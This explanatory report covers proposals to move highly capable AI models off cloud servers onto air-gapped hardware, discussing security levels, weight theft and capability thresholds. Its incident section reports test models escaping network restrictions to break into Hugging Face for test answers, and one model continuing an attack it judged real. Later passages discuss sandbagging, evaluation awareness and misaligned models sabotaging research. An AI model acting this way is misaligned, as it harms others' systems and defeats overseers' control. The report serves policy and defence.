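# Restricting cloud deployment of AI models by capability, and moving advanced models to air-gapped systems

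## What separates a cloud server from an air-gapped one?

Most people who use an advanced AI model reach it over the internet and never hold a copy. The model runs in a data center, often one owned by a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing to many customers at once. Some researchers and security experts want models whose abilities pass a set level to leave general cloud servers and run only on isolated hardware. In the strictest version, that hardware sits behind an air gap, with no network link to the outside. Armed forces and some industrial plants have long kept computers off outside networks for much the same reasons. Isolation is an awkward fit for an AI model, though, because much of the model's value comes from being available to a great many people.

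### One request through a cloud service

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets them by training the model on huge amounts of text and other data, and for the largest models they fill terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough of the right chips can run the model. Running it to produce output is called inference.

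*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the parts of a data center that handle a request, such as a customer asking an AI service to summarize a contract. The request first reaches an AI gateway, the one point through which outside programs reach the model. The gateway counts how much text the customer is sending, enforces usage limits, filters out forbidden or sensitive content, and passes the request to a suitable server. On that server, specialized chips keep the weights in very fast memory. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chips often have to read the weights from memory again for each token, which is partly why inference on a large model needs such expensive machines. The answer then goes back to the customer, and the operator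 commonly logs both the question and the reply. If the service also looks things up in a company's files or a live database, it opens further connections to systems outside the data center.

The weights never leave the building during this exchange, and the customer receives only text. This matters because the weights are by far the most expensive part of the system to produce and among the cheapest to use. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights. The thief could then run the model without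 going through the gateway and its filters and logs.

The contract summary is an example of external deployment, the use of a model by customers or the public. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, and it can begin well before any customer has access. RAND treats the two as separate environments to protect, alongside training, research on trained models, and on-premises deployment, in which another organization runs the model on its own machines. On-premises deployment puts the weights at the customer's site, so the developer has to rely on the customer's security.

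### Degrees of isolation

Several arrangements fall between a rented server on the open internet and one in a sealed room. The table gives the typical form of each, but real facilities often mix them.

| Where the model runs | Who can reach the machine | How data gets in and out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared public cloud | Anyone online can send requests to the service; other customers' programs may run on the same hardware; the provider's staff maintain it | Automatically, over the internet |
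| Dedicated servers | One customer has the machines to itself; the provider's staff usually still maintain them | Automatically, over the internet or a private line |
| Offline environment | Staff and systems on the operator's internal network | Over internal links, with no live internet access from the machine itself |
| Government classified cloud | Users and technicians with security clearances, on a classified network | Automatically within that network; through controlled transfer points from outside it |
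| Air-gapped facility | People at the site and machines on its own closed network | By hand, on a disk or other physical medium |

Sharing hardware also creates risk. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which a hostile program escapes its virtual machine and gets into the underlying computer or neighboring memory. A dedicated server isn't shared with other customers, but it is still connected to the network, and a stolen administrator's password is as useful there as on a shared server.

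The classified cloud is the hardest to place on the scale. The public can't reach it, but an official with the right clearance can use it much like any other cloud from a terminal hundreds of miles away, because that terminal is on the same classified network. A system can therefore be both a cloud and air-gapped, since "cloud" describes how users get their computing and "air-gapped" describes whether one network is connected to another.

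### What counts as an air gap

NIST's *Glossary* gives the standard American definition of an air gap, taken from a glossary by the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the US government's most sensitive systems. It defines an air gap as an interface between two systems at which the systems "are not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated", so data moves across only when a person moves it. The wording goes back to *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), which gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk from one to the other.

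Under this definition, a machine can only be air-gapped from a particular system. The definition also has a weakness, since it mentions physical connection but not radio, and so does not quite rule out Wi-Fi. In a discussion among people who write security rules for website certificates, Ben Wilson raised the idea of adding "or wirelessly", which Josefowitz (2022) quotes in a reply, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*.

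Read strictly, the glossary's definition of an air gap excludes some equipment that people associate with air gaps, such as data diodes. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes a data diode as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. If the diode points inward, an intruder on the inside cannot use it to send anything out. But a diode is a physical link, and it transfers data without anyone carrying a disk. A facility that relies on diodes may therefore be very secure and still not meet the definition.

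Commercial usage is looser. TechTarget's *air gapping* entry includes "logical" air gaps, which separate systems on the same network by means such as encryption and access controls. IBM's *What is an air gap?* also lists logical and cloud air gaps, but says they are less secure than physical ones. Government usage varies too. NIST's *logical perimeter* entry notes that people commonly use "air gap" for the point at which a human reviewer checks what leaves a system. A claim that a model runs "air-gapped" therefore does not by itself show whether the system is physically connected to an outside network.

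People most often confuse an air gap with the mere absence of live internet access, and this is also the most important confusion for AI. A developer may train or test a model in an offline environment, where the model cannot open a web page or send a message to an outside server. This is considerably weaker than an air gap. The servers usually remain on the company's internal network, together with machines that schedule jobs, store logs and serve the staff, and some of those machines have their own internet connections. Typically, a firewall or a software setting then keeps the model offline. NIST's guide describes a firewall as a gateway that restricts traffic to and from "one of the connected networks", so a path to the outside still exists and a rule blocks it. An engineer can change that rule by mistake, and an intruder (or, conceivably, a capable model) that gains enough control of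 the network can change it on purpose. An air gap does not depend on such a rule, because the system has no network connection to the outside.

An air gap can still be breached. RAND lists 38 ways attackers might get at a model's weights, including digital access to air-gapped networks.

### Thresholds and security levels

A rule that applies only to dangerous models needs a way to identify them. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, for instance in cyberattack, at which stricter rules apply to a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, used as a stand-in for capability.

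When a model exceeds the capability threshold, the developer still has to know which attackers to keep out, because security that stops an amateur won't stop an intelligence service. Much of the later debate uses the scale from RAND's study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each of the 38 attacks. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The right-hand column of the table lists only the few measures that bear most directly on where and how a developer keeps the weights.

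| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | An ordinary cloud data center, with access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage on servers only, never on staff devices; guards at the data center |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Dedicated devices; access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
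| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data and code from a machine's operator even while the machine is using them. A developer on rented servers would then no longer have to trust the cloud provider with a readable copy of the weights.

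SL4 and SL5 differ partly in the frequency of the attacks they address. The leading cyber powers can mount SL4 operations more than a hundred times a year, whereas SL5 concerns the few targets on which such a state uses its best people and tools. RAND says a system at one of the lower levels can "likely" stop its attackers, but describes an SL5 system only as one for which somebody could plausibly make that claim. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would take help from the national security community. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not feasibly defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

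That last judgment links weight security to air gaps, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The experts agreed fairly closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that they do not determine which level a given model needs.

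The SL5 benchmark also has an exception. It requires the weights to be kept on a network with no outside connection "except for production use", meaning when the model is serving users. RAND assumed that common uses of these models require them to be online, and it called for research into special hardware that would let a model in service meet SL5. Even the strictest level, in its 2024 form, was therefore compatible in principle with a model that answers questions from the public.

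### Three rules that people run together

Taking powerful models "off the cloud" can refer to any of three rules, and a developer can follow one without following the others.

A ban on external deployment restricts who may use a model by keeping it from customers, including those who would misuse it. The company's own staff may still use it on rented servers with an ordinary internet connection. A thief who breaks into those servers gets the same weights as if the model had been on public sale. A company can therefore announce that it is withholding a model without disclosing where the model runs.

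A duty to secure a model's weights is meant to prevent them from being copied. A developer could meet a demanding version of this duty, such as SL4, and still take requests from the public, because customers receive only the model's outputs. The duty does little about a customer with a valid account and bad intentions, who can use the model without stealing the weights.

A requirement to run the model only on isolated hardware governs where inference happens. It applies to the company's researchers as much as its customers, and it would interrupt an AI company's ordinary work, which the other two rules need not do. It still allows some external deployment, such as a defense ministry running a copy in its own air-gapped facility. Isolation alone does not guarantee that the weights stay inside a facility, because someone whose job is to carry disks across the gap could take out a disk that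 contains them. A facility therefore needs separate controls on what is removed by hand.

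## Why move a capable model off the cloud, and who proposes it?

People who want advanced AI models on isolated hardware are worried about three harms: a foreign state might steal the weights, a customer might use the model to do damage, or the model might do something nobody authorized, such as breaking into another company's computers. Isolating the hardware partly protects against theft and unauthorized action. It does much less to prevent misuse, which depends mostly on who gets an account.

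### From confining an AI to guarding its weights

The idea of confining a dangerous AI is decades older than today's models. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that it would not work, because an AI that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them advice that also set it free. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, tried out a version of this by playing a confined AI in text conversations with people who had said they would not release one. Some of them released him, but he never published the conversations, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

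Ten years later the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated confinement as a computer security problem, to be solved by restricting the machine's inputs and outputs. He also suspected that more intelligent systems would be more likely to escape. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, recommended confinement only as a supplement to giving an AI acceptable goals. These writers were thinking of a future machine far more intelligent than the people guarding it. They worried about those people as much as the technical barriers, because an air gap is little use if the AI can persuade someone to carry it out on a disk.

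RAND's 2024 study, which introduced the five security levels, treated isolation mainly as a way to keep outsiders from breaking in and stealing a model's weights. A project at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, later took up the highest level, SL5. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force says it aims to enable American AI companies to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, and it leaves that decision to them. The group expects that, if nothing changes, AI systems will be able to automate AI research before anyone has reached SL5.

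The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) came out of several months of work with AI companies, government partners and security experts. It mostly addresses spying, but it also takes up the older worry about misaligned models, whose aims differ from their developer's. It treats such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat, which might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. According to the standard, defenses against states also address much of this threat. It leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned models for a later version.

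### Theft by a state

The standard's chapter *Threat Model* describes a theft operation comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of anything public and work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The thieves would gain more from having a model that can almost do AI research by itself than from saving the cost of training, because they could use the model to build better ones.

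This also answers part of the objection that an air gap destroys a model's value by cutting off its customers. The standard predicts that as AI research becomes automated, more of a leading model's value will come from the developer's own research and less from sales. A company could then isolate its best internal model and keep selling a weaker one from the cloud. But this argument depends on a forecast, and it is weaker for a developer that still relies on selling its best model.

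Preventing theft is the clearest reason to isolate hardware. RAND thought commercial security could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable state, and an air gap removes that connection. Without it, a foreign agency can't steal the model entirely from abroad. It has to get someone or something into the building, or compromise equipment on its way there.

Such agencies have the means to try. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reprints RAND's list of 38 kinds of attack. Fifteen come under physical access, supply chains or human intelligence, and they include bribery, extortion, planted employees and armed break-ins. An air gap makes theft harder for a bribed engineer, who must carry terabytes past a guard instead of sending them over a network, but it doesn't prevent the bribe. It also doesn't protect a model's answers once they reach customers. A rival can train its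 own model on a large collection of those answers, a technique called distillation, which is partly why the SL5 standard lists a model's outputs among the things to protect.

Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, does not expect companies to build this kind of security unprompted. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state compromises its model, and it will fall behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they do not. Nevo therefore wants the US Defense or Energy Department to support small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them jointly with industry.

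Under Nevo's plan, the pilot facilities would also serve as "emergency" shelters for models found after training to be critical to secure. This comes especially close to moving a model off the cloud once it proves too capable. Developers often cannot know in advance what a model will be able to do, so a rule that isolates models by capability needs somewhere to put one at short notice. Nevo's immediate aim is only to have the option available. The government could later require companies to use such security, pay them to use it, or leave the choice to them.

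### Misuse by customers

Moving a model to an air-gapped system doesn't stop customers from misusing it if they can still get answers from it. If staff carry customers' questions in and the replies out, a customer who wants help with a cyberattack gets the same help, only later. The developer could stop that customer from misusing the model by closing their account, even if the model stayed on rented servers.

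The danger of misuse is mainly a reason to limit access, with measures such as identity checks, filters and a short list of approved users. Isolation can even make misuse harder to stop, because when a customer runs the model in its own air-gapped facility, the developer can no longer see the requests or cut the customer off. Isolation's one advantage here is that it enforces access limits well. Someone who steals an approved user's password can use a cloud service from anywhere, but would have to enter a sealed facility to use a model kept there.

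That strictness is a drawback when the people kept out need the model for defense. In August 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned that AI-enabled attacks would spread within months. According to The Irish Times (2026), the signatories wanted AI companies to provide their best models to hospitals and infrastructure providers to help them prepare. Several signatories sell AI models or security products, so the advice suits their business. But it is hard to see how a hospital could repair its systems in time if it could use the model only by sending someone to a guarded site.

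Another question is who draws up the list of approved users. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fortune (2026) in comments about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model that private companies should not make such high-stakes decisions alone and that an agency should oversee them. Such an agency could decide who may use a model without having any say in where it runs.

### When the model itself breaks in

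Until the summer of 2026, the danger of a model breaking out of its developer's systems had been explored mostly in thought experiments and laboratory tests. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the break-in.

OpenAI had been using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could carry out advanced cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure their full ability, the company had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and turned off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. It ran the test in what it described as a highly isolated environment, without direct internet access. The models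 got past the network restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they found solutions to the test problems in a live database. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the activity, and OpenAI's security team had also noticed something wrong.

Reports differ on how many services the models reached. In its July 28 update, OpenAI said that they had entered Hugging Face's platform and had also used four accounts on four other services, five services in all. Some press reports gave the total as four, apparently because they counted Hugging Face among the four or left it out. The models only read from two of the four accounts and used the other two during the operation. OpenAI had also found a few accounts that its models had entered during other tests.

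Other developers soon reported similar cases. Anthropic reviewed its tests and found three in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One older model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) also reports that a Meta model hacked another company and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test.

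These cases fit the argument for isolated hardware well, because an air gap would not have depended on the network restrictions that OpenAI's models overcame, or on the setting that somebody got wrong in Anthropic's case.

The models do not seem to have been trying to escape, unlike Vinge's prisoner, who schemes for its freedom. By OpenAI's account, its models were after the solutions to a test, and Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals of their own. This matters less than one might expect, because a network link is equally useful for escaping and for getting a high score, and removing it hinders both.

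The incidents are weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, because OpenAI had set its models to attack and had removed safeguards that customers' requests normally pass through. The incidents show that a model can break out of a fairly strict test environment, but not how often the public version would try. The remedy is also harder to apply to customers. A test can run without the internet, but many customers pay for an AI agent so that it can search the web, send messages and work in their online accounts.

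Isolation protects other people's computers better than it protects the developer from its own model. Even inside a sealed facility, a misaligned model could sabotage the developer's research or insert flaws into code that staff later take outside the facility.

### Calls for a "true air gap"

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, people in the security industry said its test environment had not been isolated enough. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, said that "you need true air gap so that these agents can't jump" (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said developers should "definitely" consider that kind of stronger isolation. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology, a technology services firm, said the industry needed a safe place to test such models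 and pointed to his own company's test center.

All three were talking about where to test a model, and none proposed taking models away from paying customers. They all work for firms that sell security services, and Konrad was describing one of his firm's products. Their advice may still be right, since it follows from what happened, but it is not independent support for a wider rule.

A broader appeal came in October, when 420 scientists, including Bengio and leading computer security researchers such as Dan Boneh of Stanford, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They recommended that organizations "developing, deploying, and testing cyber-capable AI models" should "initially default to airgapping" them. Read strictly, the recommendation would remove every such model from the public cloud, at least for a time, because it covers deployment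 as well as testing.

But the signatories do not say how capable a model must be to count as "cyber-capable", and they explain airgapping only as disconnecting from the internet. OpenAI's test environment already had no direct internet access, so a developer who read that explanation loosely could follow the advice while changing very little.

The scientists do not seem to want permanent isolation either. They call for an international body to set standards for containment methods that, unlike an air gap, would let models use the internet. They also acknowledge that the summer's incidents can be seen as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security, which stronger sandboxes (closed-off environments for running untrusted software) and better procedures could have prevented. If so, the air gap is a temporary measure until sandboxes improve. The Center for AI Safety estimated in its newsletter,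 *AISN #78*, that computer security would need years before it could contain models reliably, and that AI capabilities were advancing much faster.

### Who would isolate what

No proposal in the table below would legally require every developer to move every model past a set threshold onto isolated hardware. Those that call for isolation are voluntary or leave open whether it would be mandatory, and those that would bind companies do not settle on isolation as the safeguard.

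*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make American companies tell the government how they protect their weights. These duties could become stricter as models became more capable, for example by following RAND's security levels. RAND's SL5 includes an isolated network, so making SL5 compulsory would come close to requiring isolation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have US agencies sort models into hazard levels, much as they already do with nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, and choose safeguards for each level, which could include an air gap for the highest.

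The summer's incidents also led to other kinds of response. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on July 23, would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, Campbell (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided on its own to end internet access for frontier models during training (*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

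| Proposal or policy | What would trigger it | What it would isolate | Voluntary or binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL5 benchmark | The developer's judgment that a model needs SL5 | The weights, except while the model serves users | Voluntary |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | A capability threshold that the developer sets | Systems with direct access to the weights, with internal research as a main use | Voluntary |
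| Nevo | A model becomes critical to national security | Running the model at first, then full-scale facilities | Left open |
| Security experts quoted by Alspach | The most powerful cyber abilities | Testing | Voluntary |
| *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* | A model is "cyber-capable", which the letter leaves undefined | Development, testing and customer use, at first | Voluntary |
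| OpenAI's policy, reported by Campbell | A frontier model is in training | Training, from the internet only | Voluntary |
| White House accord, reported by Mascellino | A company signs | Covers internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Growing capability and risk | Not fixed; security duties could tighten over time | Binding, if enacted |
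| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | A hazard level set by government | Not fixed; agencies would choose the safeguards | Binding, if enacted |

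## Which capabilities would trigger the move, and can they be measured?

A binding rule would have to specify how capable a model must be before it needs isolation, which neither October's open letter nor the SL5 standard does. AI companies' own safety policies are the obvious place to look, since they already list abilities that call for stricter treatment, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

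### How a threshold is built

A usable capability threshold consists of an ability, a test for it, a score or judgment that counts as crossing the threshold, and a safeguard that follows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attacks small, such as by carrying out a whole operation against a "reasonably hardened" target. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human involvement.

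OpenAI can't test models by attacking real hospitals and power stations, so it uses proxy tasks that resemble such attacks and are easier to score. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new legal requirements, explains how it uses these scores to make decisions. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. A low score can help rule that out, but a high score doesn't prove it, so OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get the model to do dangerous work, and makes a "holistic judgment". An internal advisory group then recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them.

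If the answer is High, OpenAI must secure the model to a matching standard and guard against misuse before customers get it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal form of such a rule as an if-then pair: if a measure of danger reaches a set value, a measure of protection must reach one too. The paper scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. The scores cover only written policies, and Anthropic and Google have since revised theirs.

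A threshold can include numbers and still be hard to measure. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Anthropic gives the example that if a normal year of progress is equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a year at double speed would be equivalent to about 81 times as much. But applying this test requires an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

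In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based that decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document dated one day earlier gave the company's view that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. This is awkward for a rule about where models may run, because the company has met the threshold but there is no particular model to move.

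### What crossing a threshold triggers

None of the four companies compared here lists moving a model to isolated hardware as a response when it crosses a capability threshold. They mostly promise better security and limits on release, and they leave themselves a lot of discretion.

OpenAI's framework has the clearest rule for halting development. If a model reaches Critical, the company must stop developing it further until it has written an adequate standard for safeguards and security controls and met it. That standard need not include an air gap. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, so the rule may change soon.

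Anthropic plans to keep or improve its current protections, known as ASL-3, for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, regardless of what its competitors do. These protections include filters on dangerous requests and controls on who may bypass them. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models can do the work of the few specialists able to design new weapons of this kind, or can automate research. SL4 includes isolated storage for the model weights, so this recommendation is the closest any of the four comes to isolated hardware, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

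Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter on this point. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model that passes the automated-research threshold only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattack, the capability that prompted the summer's calls for air gaps.

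Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Since April 2026 the company has also used Tracked Capability Levels to catch significant but less extreme risks sooner. For misuse, Google now aims for a standard it calls Security Level 2+. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the April update, describes this as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This standard is some way below SL4 and further below SL5.

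Google can also accept a different level of security if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies judge their security against one another's, all their standards could weaken. When a model crosses one of Google's misuse thresholds, the company requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment, so its staff may keep using the model without them.

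G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making. If a model approaches one of them, G42 says it will add safeguards, change how the system behaves or limit its deployment.

| Company | Security | Limit on deployment | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own High standard, at the High level | At High, no release until it has reduced the risk enough | At Critical, until it has specified good enough safeguards |
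| Anthropic | ASL-3 or better for weapons risks; SL4 only as advice to the industry | Filters, with exemptions for trusted users | A delay, in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Google | Security Level 2+ for misuse, or another level it judges adequate | No external release until it judges the remaining risk acceptable | Implied if it judges security inadequate |
| G42 | Additional safeguards | Possible as a model nears a threshold | Not among its announced responses |

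A government could borrow these descriptions of dangerous abilities, but it would have to write its own requirement to isolate a model. It would also have to decide how much harm justifies isolation, and OpenAI's own two frameworks set different thresholds for harm. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework it wrote to meet legal requirements sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

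### Counting operations instead

A regulator that distrusts company judgments could instead set a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10²⁶. Both tied legal duties to their thresholds, but neither addressed air gaps.

Compute thresholds are attractive mostly for practical reasons. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training begins, and others can check the figure afterwards. Training at this scale costs millions of dollars, so the threshold also does not affect universities and small companies. An early estimate would be especially useful for isolation, because the developer could prepare an isolated site before the model exists. If it waited for a capability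 test, the weights of a dangerous model might already have spent months on connected servers.

There is no agreed way to count training compute, so the number is a little less objective than it looks. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The EU also counts later work to improve the model, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset.

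The bigger problem is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. The article cites research estimating that, every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling their training compute would. At that pace, three years would bring four doublings, so a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched with about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold.

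A fixed compute threshold also covers a growing number of harmless models over time. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, a rate that takes it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half. By the time many developers can afford to train a model just above the threshold, such a model may be quite ordinary.

No one can set the threshold just below the dangerous level either, because some abilities appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from how tests are scored, since a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual improvement. The article responds that exact success is often what matters. This seems right for cyberattacks, since a break-in that almost works does little harm.

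The article therefore recommends using training compute only to decide which models must undergo capability tests. Regulators would then use the test results alone to decide whether a model must move to isolated hardware. A harmless model above the compute threshold would face an unnecessary round of testing rather than an unnecessary move, so regulators can set the threshold low. Some dangerous models will still fall below it. For example, a developer that distills a small model from a large one's answers may give it dangerous abilities with very little training compute. Regulators would need another way to select such models for testing.

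### Why tests miss things

Capability tests are easier to get wrong than a count of operations, most often because the testers don't try hard enough. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its record of policy changes that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model try a problem several times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. But a thief with a copy of the weights could spend months on such techniques, so OpenAI has good reason to treat one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

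Google makes a similar allowance, since outsiders may work harder than its own testers to bring out a dangerous ability. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

Showing that a model is below a capability threshold has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

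A newer worry is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

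That figure doesn't mean the model behaved differently 96 percent of the time. Anthropic came closer to measuring how often it did in its own audit of the model. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic looked for cases where awareness of a test was linked to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such a link in 43 percent of the conversations it audited, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

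Both figures come from tests of how models behave, while a capability threshold depends on what a model can do. Knowing that it is being tested doesn't make a model less capable, but the model might sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of work with more than 30 advanced systems, found that models could sometimes do this when told to. There was not yet evidence that they tried it unprompted, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the report by the law firm CMS. The report's findings are about a year old, and several generations of models have followed.

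OpenAI's policy for sandbagging is to find a test that overcomes it or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says one limit of its assessment is that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities, and notice tests more often, than the company believes.

A correct test result can also go out of date. After release, a developer or customer can connect a model to new tools, or build software around it that lets it plan and retry. Fine-tuning can also add abilities, with far less computation than the original training. To allow for this, Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold safety margin in scale, but the company dropped it because its methods could not predict abilities that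 precisely. A relocation rule would therefore have to set an expiry date for each pass and require developers to retest a model after any major upgrade to the model or its tools.

### Twenty models and an imperfect test

An invented example shows how such errors add up. Suppose developers submit 20 models for testing, 2 of which are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones.

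On average, the test flags 1.6 of the 2 dangerous models and 1.8 of the 18 harmless ones. Developers then move 3.4 models to isolated hardware, and about 53 percent of those moves are unnecessary. The share is this high even with a fairly good test because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one.

A compute filter would help if it excluded only harmless models from testing. Excluding 10 of them would reduce the number of needless moves from 1.8 to 0.8, or a third of all moves, and the test would still catch as many dangerous models. But a dangerous model excluded by mistake would never be tested for the capabilities that should trigger a move.

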